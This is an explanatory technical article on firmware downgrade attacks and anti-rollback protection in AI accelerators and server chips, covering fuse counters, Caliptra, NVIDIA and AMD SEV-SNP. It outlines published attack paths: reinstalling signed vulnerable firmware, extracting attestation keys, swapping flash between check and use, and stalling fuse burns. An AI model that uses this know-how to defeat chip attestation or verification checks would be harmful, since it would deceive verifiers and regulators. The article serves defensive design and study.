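# Anti-rollback fuses and downgrade attacks on patched attestation firmware

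## Why a patched chip can still be attacked through its old firmware

Firmware is the software that runs a chip itself, below any operating system. The chip's maker writes it and updates it from time to time, often to fix a security flaw. In a downgrade attack, also called a rollback attack, the attacker reinstalls an older version that still carries the maker's valid signature, then exploits a flaw that the update had fixed. Anti-rollback protection guards against this, usually by storing the lowest permitted version in fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits that can change from 0 to 1 but not back.

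The attack does particular damage when outsiders depend on that same firmware to learn what the chip is running.

### Attestation reports and who checks them

An attestation report is a statement about a chip's firmware and settings, signed with a key that only the chip should hold. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation on current AI hardware as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, chaining back to the manufacturer. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The chain is a series of certificates in which the manufacturer certifies a key unique to one chip, and that key certifies the key that signs the report. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how this works in NVIDIA's H100, an AI processor. The factory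 burns a unique identity key into fuses, a single security processor on the chip can access it, and the key that signs reports traces back to identities embedded in the silicon.

The verifier checks the report and decides whether to trust the chip. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of attestation, assigns these two jobs to separate roles, though one party often does both. The verifier compares the report with known-good values, typically from the manufacturer, and applies its own policy. A bank's server might then refuse to transact with a machine in an unknown state, or a company might release the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only to a device whose report passes.

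### How a chip starts

When the chip powers on, it runs its boot ROM, code that the maker fixes at manufacture and nobody can patch afterwards. The boot ROM fetches the first piece of updatable firmware, usually from a flash memory chip on the same circuit board, and checks its signature. The maker produced that signature from the firmware file using a private key, and the boot ROM needs only the matching public key to verify it. The check fails if someone has altered the file. Once a file passes, it runs, then loads and checks the next piece of firmware.

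Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, traced this sequence on AMD's first-generation EPYC server processors by recording every read from the flash chip. The processor first read AMD's public key, then the operating system for a small security processor built into it. When the researchers altered the key, the reads stopped. When they altered the operating system, the processor read a backup copy from elsewhere in the flash, and when they altered the backup too, the machine reset. They inferred from this that a loader in read-only memory checks the key and the operating system. The attestation code loads later, after the security processor's operating system has checked it.

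Attestation firmware is updatable code that produces attestation reports or guards the keys that sign them. In the layered design that Birkholz and colleagues describe, each layer measures the next one before starting it, and the verifier can rely only on the manufacturer's assurance about the bottom layer. A flaw in attestation firmware can corrupt the report itself, whereas a flaw in an ordinary program results, at worst, in an accurate report that lists a bad program.

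### Version 3 and version 4

Suppose an AI chip runs version 3 of its attestation firmware. A researcher discovers that a malformed message from the host computer lets the sender run code inside the firmware and read the key that signs attestation reports. The maker fixes the flaw, then signs and publishes version 4. The chip owner installs it, and the malformed message stops working. "Chip owner" here means whoever possesses the chip and controls its storage, host software and power.

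But version 3 and its signature still exist. Publishing version 4 changes neither of them, nor the public key the boot ROM uses to check them, so version 3 will pass the signature check for as long as the chip works. The owner writes version 3 back to the flash and restarts the chip. The boot ROM verifies the signature and starts the old firmware. The owner then sends the malformed message and reads out the key.

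The signature check has worked correctly here. It establishes who wrote the firmware and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the firmware is safe to run today. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that the signature check at startup, with the hardware behind it, ensures that the processor runs only "authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". Version 3 is both, so their white paper lists software rollback as a separate threat.

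MITRE's *CWE-1328*, an entry in a public catalogue of hardware and software weaknesses, covers chips that let an attacker change the stored security version number and so return the boot firmware to a vulnerable version. PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals* points out that exploiting a well-known flaw in old firmware is much easier than finding a new one in the latest release. The patch can even help the attacker, because comparing version 3 with the patched version 4 shows where the flaw was.

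A firmware rollback replaces the code a chip runs with an older signed version. A data rollback restores an older copy of what the code had saved, without changing the code itself. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who keeps resetting a counter of failed password attempts to get unlimited guesses.

Downgrades of this kind have worked on ordinary phones. In *Downgrade Attack on TrustZone*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested two Google Nexus models, a Samsung Galaxy S7 and a Huawei Mate 9, all of which keep sensitive functions in a protected area of the processor. After gaining administrator rights on each phone, they replaced the protected programs with older signed copies, and every phone accepted them. On the Nexus 6, they then successfully attacked the restored program with a published exploit that Google's newer software had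 blocked. Qualcomm, which made the protected system in some of these phones, had provided a field for a version number, but most of the software images the researchers examined had it set to 0.

One remedy is for the maker to withdraw the signing key, but this invalidates every release the key signed, including version 4, until the maker signs the good ones again with a new key and gets them to every customer. AMD told Buhren and colleagues that an update could switch its EPYC chips to a different key by changing a fuse setting. The researchers then examined ten firmware files from five motherboard vendors, about a year after others had reported the flaws, and found no sign that AMD had used this option. Chen and colleagues considered giving every version its own signing key but judged this hard to do across a whole industry, especially for older devices.

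### Two questions

How much harm the old firmware can do depends on whether the owner can make the chip run version 3 again and, if so, whether they can pass the chip off as running version 4.

An owner may be able to bring back version 3 without being able to disguise it as version 4. The chip then has a known flaw, but its reports give the version as 3, so a verifier who reads them can refuse to deal with it. If the owner can also disguise the old version, the verifier receives a correctly signed report of version 4 that no copy of version 4 produced, and cannot tell it from a real one.

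The disguise can also work without a downgrade. An owner who read out the signing key while version 3 was the newest release still has a copy after installing version 4, even if the chip refuses version 3 from then on.

Buhren and colleagues found that a fully patched AMD EPYC machine would accept any earlier signed release. They used the old flaws to extract the private identity keys of three processors, then made signatures with them that matched AMD's own certificates. Each key stayed valid for the life of its processor, whatever firmware the processor ran, so a customer could not confirm that the cloud provider had installed the update. With a key from one processor, an attacker could also target a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others) hosted on a different, patched machine. The attacker would pose as a genuine AMD machine offering to take over the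 virtual machine, and the patched host would send the memory contents in a form that the attacker could decrypt, provided that the customer had permitted such moves.

### Three defences

One defence is to make the chip refuse old versions. The maker puts a security version number (SVN) in each signed release and raises it only when a release fixes a security flaw. In the invented example, versions 1 to 3 might carry SVN 1 and version 4 SVN 2, while a later version 5 that only improves speed would keep SVN 2. The chip stores the lowest SVN it will run, and the boot ROM checks each release against this minimum before starting it. Once the minimum is 2, the chip will not run version 3, even if its signature is valid.

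CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* covers Caliptra, an open-source security block that AMD, Google and Microsoft have committed to building into server chips. It assumes an attacker who controls how firmware arrives, whether from flash, a recovery interface or a network server. To block old firmware, it relies on tamper-resistant storage for the minimum SVN, signed files that declare their own SVN, and ROM code that compares the two. Someone must also have raised the minimum, a step known as a commit. MITRE warns that an adversary who can raise the stored number can block every future update.

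A versioned key prevents an attacker from passing off old firmware as the patched version. The chip derives its signing key from a root secret placed in it at manufacture and the version of the firmware it is starting. In the main Caliptra specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), the boot ROM mixes a device secret with a hash of the first updatable code and computes a key pair from the result, so different code yields a different key. An owner who breaks into version 3 therefore gets only version 3's key, which cannot sign as version 4.

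The defence fails if the flaw in version 3 exposes the root secret, because the owner can then compute the key for any version. EPYC's design would have had this weakness. According to Buhren and colleagues, the security processor's updatable operating system read a 32-byte secret from the chip's fuses and passed it to the attestation code, which computed the identity key from it. Adding a version number to that computation would have achieved little, because the flawed code could still read the secret.

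The remaining defence is for the verifier to adopt an acceptance policy, a rule on which firmware versions to trust and until when. The owner can still run version 3, but doing so is pointless as long as the report is truthful about the version. The policy also depends on the verifier knowing that version 3 is flawed and being able to do without chips that still run it. A versioned key needs such a policy, because a genuine version 3 signature doesn't protect a verifier that still accepts version 3. The policy in turn needs the versioned key to make the reported version trustworthy. AMD's scheme already let customers set a minimum version for the firmware's programming interface. However, the processor's version number reached the customer over a channel secured by the identity key, so anyone with an extracted key could supply any number.

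### Thief, cloud host and lawful owner

How far these assumptions hold depends on who has the chip. Theft is in some ways the mildest case, because the rightful owner and the verifier are on the same side. The owner wanted the patch and probably installed it and raised the minimum firmware version before the theft. Afterward, the owner can report the loss, and the verifier can stop accepting that chip's key. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may trust devices on its own premises but not devices that others own, since physical possession makes additional attacks possible.

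A malicious cloud host has legitimate possession of the machine and temporarily holds the customer's data. It can restart the chip at any time and rewrite the flash, often over the network through the motherboard's update mechanism. Buhren and colleagues suggest two motives. An employee might want to steal data, or the company might want to save money by charging for memory encryption without providing it. Encryption prevents the host from saving memory by merging identical pages that belong to different customers. For NVIDIA's processors, Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the host may replace the firmware, move a processor between customers or remove it from the machine. The model excludes opening the package to probe the silicon, which is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. CHIPS Alliance sets a similar limit for Caliptra, which is meant to defend against attacks that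 disturb the chip's voltage or clock from outside but not against attacks that remove the package.

That line suits a cloud host better than it suits a lawful owner who has turned adversary. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider chips that would report to a regulator or a foreign government on how their owner trains AI systems, and they want protection against physical attack by opponents with the resources of a state. An owner attacking its own chips has no deadline, and there is no one else whose property is at stake to raise the alarm. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues write that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. An owner on that scale can destroy many chips while perfecting a method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers owners that are rival states, lists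 untrusted parties' control of the chips' surroundings among the severe, unsolved problems of on-chip verification. It suggests physical monitoring, for example with tamper-evident cameras, as one possible counter.

Some protections don't work when the device's owner is the attacker. *RFC 9124*, an IETF document on firmware updates for small connected devices, considers a device that has long been offline and doesn't know which release is the latest. The device can show its user the update's expiry date and ask for confirmation, which helps against an attacker on the network but not when the user is the attacker. For that case, *RFC 9124* suggests an outside check, such as a trusted time server.

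The same difficulty affects the minimum version. A thief or a cloud host may have to undo a patch that somebody else installed, but a lawful owner can decline to install version 4. The minimum then never rises, so the boot ROM still accepts version 3 and no downgrade takes place. Against that owner, the verifier has to rely on the versioned key and the acceptance policy.

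## Storing a minimum version that cannot be lowered

A minimum version protects a chip only if the chip owner cannot lower it. If it is stored in ordinary flash memory, the owner can lower it by rolling back the data. The owner copies the flash while the minimum is 1, lets an update raise it to 2, and later writes the old copy back, along with its signature if it has one. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) raises the same problem for a proposed AI chip that would run only with a regulator's licence. The owner could restore an old record of used licences and reuse a licence. Petrie suggests keeping that record in fuses, with the same kind of counter that prevents firmware rollback.

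### Places to keep the number

Fuses are on the same chip as the boot ROM and the root secret. Without physically attacking the silicon, an owner could get fresh fuses only by replacing the chip, and the new chip would have a different identity and attestation keys. The minimum version number also never crosses the circuit board, where the owner could intercept it. Capacity is limited because each fuse takes up silicon and works only once. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused bits.

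Replay-protected flash has far more room than fuses. Many phone storage chips and some solid-state drives set aside a region that accepts a write only if it comes with a code computed from a running count of earlier writes and a secret key shared with the processor. An old write message contains an old count, so the storage chip rejects it. When the processor reads the region, it sends a random number that the reply must include, which stops the owner from replaying an old reply. The region typically holds at least 128 kilobytes and costs almost nothing if the board needs the storage chip anyway.

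However, this kind of flash lets anyone who holds the key lower the number, so a flaw in the firmware that handles the key can undo the protection. The owner can also unsolder the storage chip and fit a blank one, which doesn't have the key and cannot give a valid reply. The attack fails if the boot code then stops, but if the code assumes that the board is new and sets up a fresh key, the minimum returns to zero.

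A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the standard security chip in most PCs and servers, can store the minimum version in a counter that only goes up. The TPM has no command to decrease the counter, so even compromised software cannot lower it. The counter is 64 bits wide and will not run out of version numbers. But a TPM is often a separate part, sometimes on a plug-in module, and the owner can replace it or put a device on the wires between it and the processor. To detect this, the processor must authenticate the TPM at every start, using a key and a fresh random number. If the boot ROM makes this check, it must contain all the code for the exchange, and nobody can correct that code later.

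Against a hostile owner, then, fuses are the best of these places, and the difficulty is making a small number of them last.

### Counting with bits that only go one way

A binary counter is compact, but it has to clear bits as well as set them. Counting from 3 (011) to 4 (100) means returning two bits to 0. On a Caliptra chip, a fuse write that would clear a bit fails, according to CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification*. If the chip burned only the new bit, the fuses would read 111, or 7, and the chip would reject firmware with SVN 4, 5 or 6.

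Chip designers avoid this by storing the minimum version as the number of burned bits. Zero is 0000, one is 0001, two is 0011 and three is 0111. This is usually called a thermometer code, because the ones fill up from one end. CHIPS Alliance calls it one-hot, a term that elsewhere means a code with exactly one bit set.

The thermometer code allows as many version increases as any other encoding of the same fuses. Each increase has to burn at least one fuse, so *N* fuses allow at most *N* increases, and the thermometer code reaches that limit without skipping a number. Eight fuses can represent 256 values in binary and only nine in thermometer code, but in either case the minimum version can rise at most eight times.

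Binary works for a number that the maker writes only once. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes how the company's automotive chips combine binary and thermometer codes to prevent rollback. NVIDIA burns a starting level in binary on its production line. For the early boot firmware, this field has 7 bits, enough for any value from 0 to 127. After the sale, the equipment maker can add to that level with 32 thermometer fuses, and the chip uses the sum as its minimum. A chip made after NVIDIA has fixed a flaw can therefore leave the factory with the flawed firmware already blocked and all 32 thermometer fuses unused.

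Microchip's *Anti-Rollback* describes another scheme, in which each increase in the minimum version writes the new number to a new record in one-time-programmable memory and then locks that record. This allows any version numbering, but each increase uses up a whole record.

Fuses occasionally fail. Memory designers usually guard against errors by storing extra check bits computed from the data, but in a fuse counter the check bits would be fuses too. When the counter rose a second time, some check bits would have to go back to 0, which a burned fuse cannot do. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* rules out such error correction for counters, because the integrity check will most likely fail once two bits have burned.

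CHIPS Alliance recommends storing three copies of each bit and reading the bit as 1 if any copy is 1. An SVN of 2 then takes six burned fuses. A majority vote would also work, but CHIPS Alliance prefers the any-copy rule because a fuse is far more likely to stick at 0 than to turn into a 1 by itself. The rule also suits rollback protection because a level is lost only if all three copies read 0.

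### How long the bits last

CHIPS Alliance's 2026 version of the Caliptra SVN specification assigns a 128-bit counter each to Caliptra's own firmware and to the signed manifest that covers the rest of the chip's firmware. Individual components can have their own 32-bit counters. A 32-bit counter has 10 levels if every bit is stored three times. A 128-bit counter without copies has 128 levels.

The table shows how long each counter lasts if it starts at zero and each security fix raises the minimum by one.

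| Counter | Levels | One rise a year | Two rises a year | Four rises a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, three copies | 10 | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 32 bits, no copies | 32 | 32 years | 16 years | 8 years |
| 128 bits, three copies | 42 | 42 years | 21 years | 10.5 years |
| 128 bits, no copies | 128 | 128 years | 64 years | 32 years |

CHIPS Alliance recommends three copies for the 128-bit counters as well. If the hardware has 384 fuses for the three copies, the counter keeps its 128 levels. If the copies have to fit within the original 128 bits, 42 levels remain, which is still enough for any likely service life. Small counters are more likely to run out. At two increases a year, a 10-level counter would last five years, which is too short for an AI chip used for six. The sample configuration in the SVN specification has only 8 bits per component, which would last two years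 at four increases a year, even without copies.

A counter can run out even sooner if components share it. CHIPS Alliance lets several components share a counter to save fuses, and recommends this for components that always update together. If two components shared a counter and each needed its own fix twice a year, the counter would increase four times a year.

Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* documents 255 thermometer bits, enough for almost 64 years at four version increases a year. By contrast, *How Azure Sphere prevents rollback attacks* (PennyO, 2020) explains that Azure Sphere, Microsoft's platform for connected devices, has a limited number of fuses, so Microsoft blows one only when necessary.

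Once the bits run out, the chip keeps enforcing the highest minimum but can never raise it. Suppose a 10-level counter has reached 10 and somebody finds a flaw in the current release. The maker can publish a fix, but the flawed release also meets the minimum, so the owner can still go back to it.

CHIPS Alliance expects this to be rare, because a release can raise its own SVN without raising the minimum. This saves fuses but leaves older firmware installable. It also doesn't help once a component's SVN has reached the top of its counter's range, because Caliptra's companion processor rejects any higher value. In the example, the fixed release would have to reuse SVN 10. If an attestation report gave only the SVN, a verifier could not tell the fixed release from the flawed one and would need the hash of the code.

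### The check at startup

A full Caliptra subsystem divides the work between two small processors. Caliptra itself checks firmware and guards the attestation keys. A companion called the manufacturer control unit (MCU) reads and writes the fuses. Each has its own ROM. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* sets out the ROM's side of the process, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* sets out the companion's. For Caliptra's own firmware, a start from power-off goes as follows:

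1. The MCU's ROM reads the stored minimum from the fuses and copies it into registers for Caliptra.
2. Caliptra's ROM receives the firmware image into memory inside the chip.
3. Caliptra's ROM authenticates the image. It checks the maker's public keys against a hash in the fuses, makes sure that the maker hasn't revoked the key in use, and verifies the signatures on the image's header. The header contains a hash of a table that lists each piece of firmware with its SVN.
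4. Caliptra's ROM compares the image's SVN with the minimum. If the SVN is lower, startup fails with an error. If it is equal or higher, the ROM goes on to check the hash of each piece of code.
5. If the image's SVN is higher than the minimum, Caliptra asks the MCU's ROM to burn the missing bits.

The ROM has to authenticate the image before it compares the numbers. Otherwise the owner could raise the SVN in old firmware and pass the comparison. For the counter that protects the list of component versions, CHIPS Alliance also has the MCU's ROM read the fuses back at the end to confirm that the burn worked.

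A warm reset, which restarts the chip without cutting the power, skips the check because the firmware that passed it is still in the chip's memory. An update to running firmware goes through the full check. If the new image fails, the CHIPS Alliance design has the ROM continue with the existing one.

Designs differ in what a device does after it refuses firmware. NVIDIA's automotive chips enter a recovery mode or, in some configurations, try a second copy of the firmware. When an Azure Sphere device refuses an update, it runs the last version known to work, according to PennyO.

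Anti-rollback designs also differ in which code compares the firmware's version with the minimum stored in the fuses. NVIDIA uses two kinds of check. In one, the loader checks the next piece of firmware before starting it. In the other, the firmware starts first and then checks its own version. The self-check is weaker because it relies on the old code that the chip is supposed to reject. It works only if the old release already contained a sound check and ran it before an attacker could reach the flaw. No later patch can add a check to a release that the maker has already signed. NVIDIA's boot ROM checks the first updatable boot code before starting it, and that code then checks itself as well. The firmware for some small control processors, called Falcons, has only the self-check, and NVIDIA lists a loader's check for it as "to be determined".

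### Who may burn the fuses

Anyone who could burn the fuses freely could carry out the sabotage that MITRE warns of. If they raised the minimum to 9 when the newest release had SVN 5, the chip would run nothing until the maker signed a release with SVN 9 or above. To prevent an attacker who takes over the running firmware from choosing the minimum, CHIPS Alliance allows only the MCU's ROM to burn the version fuses, before updatable firmware takes control, and the ROM accepts a new minimum only from signed images.

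For Caliptra's own firmware, the new minimum is the image's SVN, so starting a release commits the device to that minimum. For individual components, the signed list can set a minimum below the component's SVN, which lets the manufacturer delay that commitment.

On NVIDIA's automotive chips, an updatable bootloader burns the fuses. If the maker has switched on the chip's security mode, the bootloader then locks fuse programming before it hands over to the operating system, to prevent what NVIDIA calls "malicious over-ratcheting". The lock has to reset at the next start, because a permanent one would prevent the minimum version from being raised again. For Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance defines a command for writing fuses while the chip is running and leaves each chip designer to decide how to authorise it. Letting that command write to the version counters would defeat the ROM-only rule.

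An interruption during burning cannot lower the minimum. If power fails while the ROM is raising it from 2 to 4, with three copies of each bit, the fuses might read 111 111 111 000, which is 3. At the next start, the image still specifies 4, so the ROM burns the rest.

This scheme has a small gap if the power fails when only one of the three copies of the last bit has burned. The stored value is already 4 under the any-copy rule, and the ROM burns fuses only when an image requires a higher value than the one stored, so it would not burn the other two copies. The count would be correct, but the last bit would have no spare copy.

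An owner can also interrupt the burning on purpose. On a Caliptra chip this gains little, because the ROM burns the fuses before the new firmware takes control, so cutting the power stops the new firmware as well. Burning needs the right conditions, and All About Circuits warns that too long a programming pulse can overheat the fuse block and damage nearby circuits. In NVIDIA's automotive design, the bootloader checks the temperature and two supply voltages before burning. If any of them is unsuitable, it starts the chip without burning the fuses and tries again at the next boot. An owner who controls the cooling and the power supply might therefore run new firmware for years without raising the minimum.

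Caliptra also has a fuse that permanently switches off rollback protection, so that engineers can move freely between versions during development and manufacturing. Once the fuse is burned, the chip accepts firmware with any SVN and stops raising its minimum. CHIPS Alliance says makers must never burn it on production devices and that the ROM should check for this, but leaves the check to the chip's designers.

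The arrangement is risky because burning one bit removes the protection, whereas with the opposite polarity, nobody could return a chip to the unprotected state once the bit was burned. CHIPS Alliance kept the arrangement for compatibility with the existing Caliptra fuse. A verifier still has some defence, because CHIPS Alliance specifies that the ROM mixes the state of this fuse and the stored minimum into the measurements from which it derives an attestation key. A chip with protection switched off therefore signs with a different key.

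### A correct fuse and a faulty check

A chip can run firmware that is too old even when its fuses hold the correct minimum version. NIST's *CVE-2024-28183* (2024) records a flaw of this kind in the bootloader for chips from Espressif, whose ESP32 family is common in inexpensive connected devices. The bootloader compared the application's security version with the minimum in the fuses, then loaded the application from flash. Between those two steps, someone with physical access to the flash could replace the approved application with an older one, which the bootloader would then start.

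This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The fuses worked correctly, so burning more of them would not have helped, and inspecting the minimum would have shown the correct value. Encrypting the flash did not prevent the attack either. The older application came from the same device, which could presumably still decrypt it.

The remedy is to copy the image into memory that the owner cannot access, check that copy, and run the same copy. Caliptra's ROM does this by copying the image into the chip before checking it. Espressif corrected its bootloader in versions 4.4.7 and 5.2.1 of its development software, but a boot ROM with the same mistake would keep it for the life of the chip.

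### What is public about AI chips

Makers of AI accelerators have published much less about their counters than Microchip or CHIPS Alliance. The clearest statement on NVIDIA's H100 is in a product brief that Petrie quotes. According to the brief, a component called the CEC provides "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". The CEC checks the processor's firmware before allowing it to boot. Petrie infers that the H100 must have secure memory for a minimum version, but could not determine how much of that memory was free.

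Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support page for a server with H100s, lists an update for this component. The update's file name identifies the component as a CEC1736, a separate Microchip controller with its own updatable firmware. At least part of the H100's rollback protection therefore seems to sit outside the main processor, where an owner could try to replace or bypass it. This matters less if the processor also makes its own check.

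Some evidence suggests that NVIDIA's graphics chips use fuses to block older firmware. The Linux kernel's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes control processors inside these chips whose hardware verifies the signature on the most trusted firmware. The kernel's *TLV Tags in Nova Firmware Images* documents a file format in which certain firmware files come with several signatures and a "fuse version". The driver uses that number and a fuse register on the chip to select the right signature. If burning a fuse left older files without a usable signature, the chip would reject them. This would be rollback protection, although the documentation does not describe it that way.

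In another NVIDIA boot sequence, a processor called the FSP authenticates the first firmware before starting it, according to the Linux kernel documentation. This authentication alone does not stop a downgrade.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* comes closest to naming a cut-off. It warns customers who use the security features of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, that going from firmware 1.8.0 or later back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the chip refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA doesn't test the downgrade or help with it. Many machines probably already run 1.8.0 or later, since *Version 25.12.2*, NVIDIA's release notes for its H100 and H200 servers, lists version 1.8.1 of the firmware package for the part of the server that holds the processors.

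Intel's public documentation covers the software interface. The *Firmware Security Version* page of oneAPI, a programming standard that Intel leads, describes one function that reads the SVN from the fuses and another that sets it. A device with a higher SVN will not accept an image with a lower one. The page describes this as a restriction on flashing (installing firmware), but does not specify whether the device also compares the versions at every start. If it checks only during flashing, an owner could avoid the check by writing an old image directly to the flash chip. A check at every start would catch that image. The page also does not name the chips that have the feature or give the number of fuses it uses.

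Unlike these designs, Caliptra's is open to inspection. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of slides, lists graphics processors among Caliptra's intended uses and NVIDIA among its founding companies. But the public specification leaves important choices to each chip's designer, including the number of component counters and the bits in each. Version checks on individual components are optional. If a component has no fuses assigned to it, the chip starts it without an individual check and logs a warning, although it still applies the minimum version for the manifest as a whole. An outsider who knew that an accelerator contained Caliptra therefore could not tell from that alone which of its firmware the fuses protect.

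None of these documents gives the number of version fuses on a particular AI accelerator or the minimum firmware version that its chips currently enforce. An outsider would have to learn the minimum from the chip itself. Petrie proposes including it in the attestation report, so that a regulator can confirm that an owner has both installed the new firmware and raised the minimum.

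## Deciding when to raise the minimum version

Installing a patch and raising the minimum version can be separate steps, so someone has to decide how long to wait between them. Until the minimum rises, the chip owner can reinstall the flawed release. Raising it removes that option for everyone, even if the new release turns out to be faulty.

Faulty releases are common enough to matter when deciding whether to raise the minimum version. NVIDIA advises customers who use one security mode of its Hopper servers to install firmware 1.7.0, because under 1.6.0 a processor might lose its connection to the host during startup. Lenovo withdrew version 1.49 of the startup firmware for one of its laptops after reports that a Lenovo cloud feature had stopped working. One owner had already installed it, suspected it of causing a different problem, and wanted to return to 1.40, the newest version still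 on Lenovo's website. The laptop has a menu option to turn off rollback prevention, but nobuto-m reports in *No, you can't downgrade T14 Gen 3 AMD's UEFI BIOS* that the downgrade was impossible even with that protection turned off.

### One update from release to commit

Suppose an operator has 10,000 of the AI chips from the earlier example, all running the flawed version 3, with SVN 1. The maker releases version 4, with SVN 2, on 2 March.

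| Date | Step | Firmware on most chips | Minimum SVN | Will version 3 start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The maker releases version 4 | Version 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 9 March | The operator tries version 4 on 100 chips | Version 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 April | The operator installs version 4 on the rest | Version 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 20 April | The operator commits every chip | Version 4 | 2 | No |

An attacker who controls one of these machines can use version 3 for 49 days after the fix comes out. For the first 35 days, most of the chips are still running version 3, so the attacker doesn't need a downgrade. The delay between installing the fix and committing it accounts for only the last 14 days.

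The wait gives faults time to appear. If version 4 leaks memory and crashes after three weeks of continuous running, the 100 trial chips start crashing on 30 March. The operator puts them back on version 3 and postpones the rollout. If the operator had installed version 4 and committed every chip on 2 March, all 10,000 would have started crashing on 23 March. They could not have gone back to version 3, so the operator would have had to wait for a version 5 to be developed.

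How long to wait depends mostly on how soon attackers can use the flaw. If a working exploit is public on the day of the release, seven weeks is a long time, and the operator may have to limit the trial to a few days. If the flaw is hard to exploit and nobody has published the details, a month's trial is less risky. In either case, it helps to set a date in advance for raising the minimum version, because people may forget this last step once the chip is working well on version 4.

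Some designs don't let operators try a release without raising the minimum version. On a Caliptra chip, starting a release raises the minimum for Caliptra's own firmware to that release's SVN, so the 100 trial chips could not have gone back to a lower SVN. The trial would still have spared the other 9,900 chips.

NVIDIA's warning against returning from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier also applies as soon as the newer firmware is installed, with no mention of a trial period or separate commit. An operator updating from 1.7.1 could miss the warning because it appears only in the separate compatibility table. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* does not repeat it, although the guide covers a release that includes version 1.9.0 of the firmware package for the processors.

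An owner who wants to keep version 3 usable, of course, never reaches 20 April.

### AMD's three version numbers

AMD's server processors let the operator run a new firmware release before committing to it. SEV-SNP, which uses this arrangement, encrypts a customer's virtual machine and produces attestation reports about it. It succeeded the scheme that Buhren and colleagues broke and first appeared in the third generation of EPYC processors, codenamed Milan.

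AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines a TCB version as a set of SVNs, one for each component that a report depends on. Milan and its successor, Genoa, have four such components: the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SNP firmware that produces the reports, and the microcode, which is updatable code inside the main processor cores. The later Turin generation adds a fifth, FMC.

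The chip keeps track of several TCB versions at once:

- The current TCB version describes the firmware that is running now.
- The committed TCB version is the limit for rollback.
- The reported TCB version determines which key signs the attestation report.

Under the rule in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), the reported version is never higher than the committed version, which is never higher than the current version. Firmware is provisional while the current version is higher than the committed one.

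The next table follows the SNP firmware's SVN through the update in the example, as it would look on an AMD chip.

| Moment | Current | Committed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Version 4 installed provisionally | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| After the commit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After the commit, with the new key held back | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The host's hypervisor, the program that runs the customers' virtual machines, controls each step. It installs new SNP firmware with the command DOWNLOAD_FIRMWARE_EX, and can do this while the virtual machines keep running. AMD gives the example of a machine that starts with version 1.51.1 from flash and then provisionally installs 1.51.21. The host can then commit to 1.51.21 with the command SNP_COMMIT, or go back to 1.51.1. The firmware rejects every other change, including a further upgrade. A host that relies on live updates therefore has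 to commit to each new release before it can install the next.

If the new firmware detects that it cannot continue safely, it tries to return to the committed version by itself. If that fails, AMD recommends restarting the machine. Some older Milan firmware cannot go back automatically. It can end up in a state where only the install command works properly, and the host has to supply the committed image again. Operators planning a trial should therefore keep a copy of that image. The host can also skip the trial by setting a flag in the install command that commits the new firmware immediately.

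Provisional firmware behaves like committed firmware, except that the key that signs its reports never corresponds to a TCB version higher than the committed one. In the second row of the table, the chip is running the fix but signs reports as if it were not, because its owner could still undo the fix.

Each new TCB version brings a new signing key, and verifiers need a certificate for that key. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a 2026 primer on the technology, explains that AMD's certificate service needs time to make the new certificates available. The reported version exists to cover this delay. The host can commit and then set the reported version back for a while, as in the last row. The primer also describes a fourth value, the launch TCB version, which records what the chip was running when the customer's virtual machine started.

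AMD's specification contradicts itself about what happens when the host passes a zero for the reported version. One section says the firmware resets the reported version to the current version, while another says it resets it to the committed version. The current and committed versions differ only during a trial. The second reading fits Powell's rule, since the first would let provisional firmware report a version the chip has not committed to.

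Powell recommends that customers treat the current version as information only and check whether the committed version fixes every flaw they care about. This is sound advice if the report is honest, because a host could show version 4 as the current version and return to version 3 a minute later. But if version 3's signing key has leaked, anyone who holds it can sign a report with any committed version in it. The reported version must therefore also be high enough that the signature comes from a key the flaw did not expose.

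### What SNP_COMMIT locks

*The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists SNP_COMMIT as a hypervisor command, so the host chooses when to commit, even though the customer doesn't trust the host in AMD's threat model. The customer can only withhold secrets until a report shows a high enough committed version.

The command copies the entire current TCB version into the committed one, including the SVNs of the bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SNP firmware and the microcode. This does not necessarily mean that the chip will then refuse older versions of all four.

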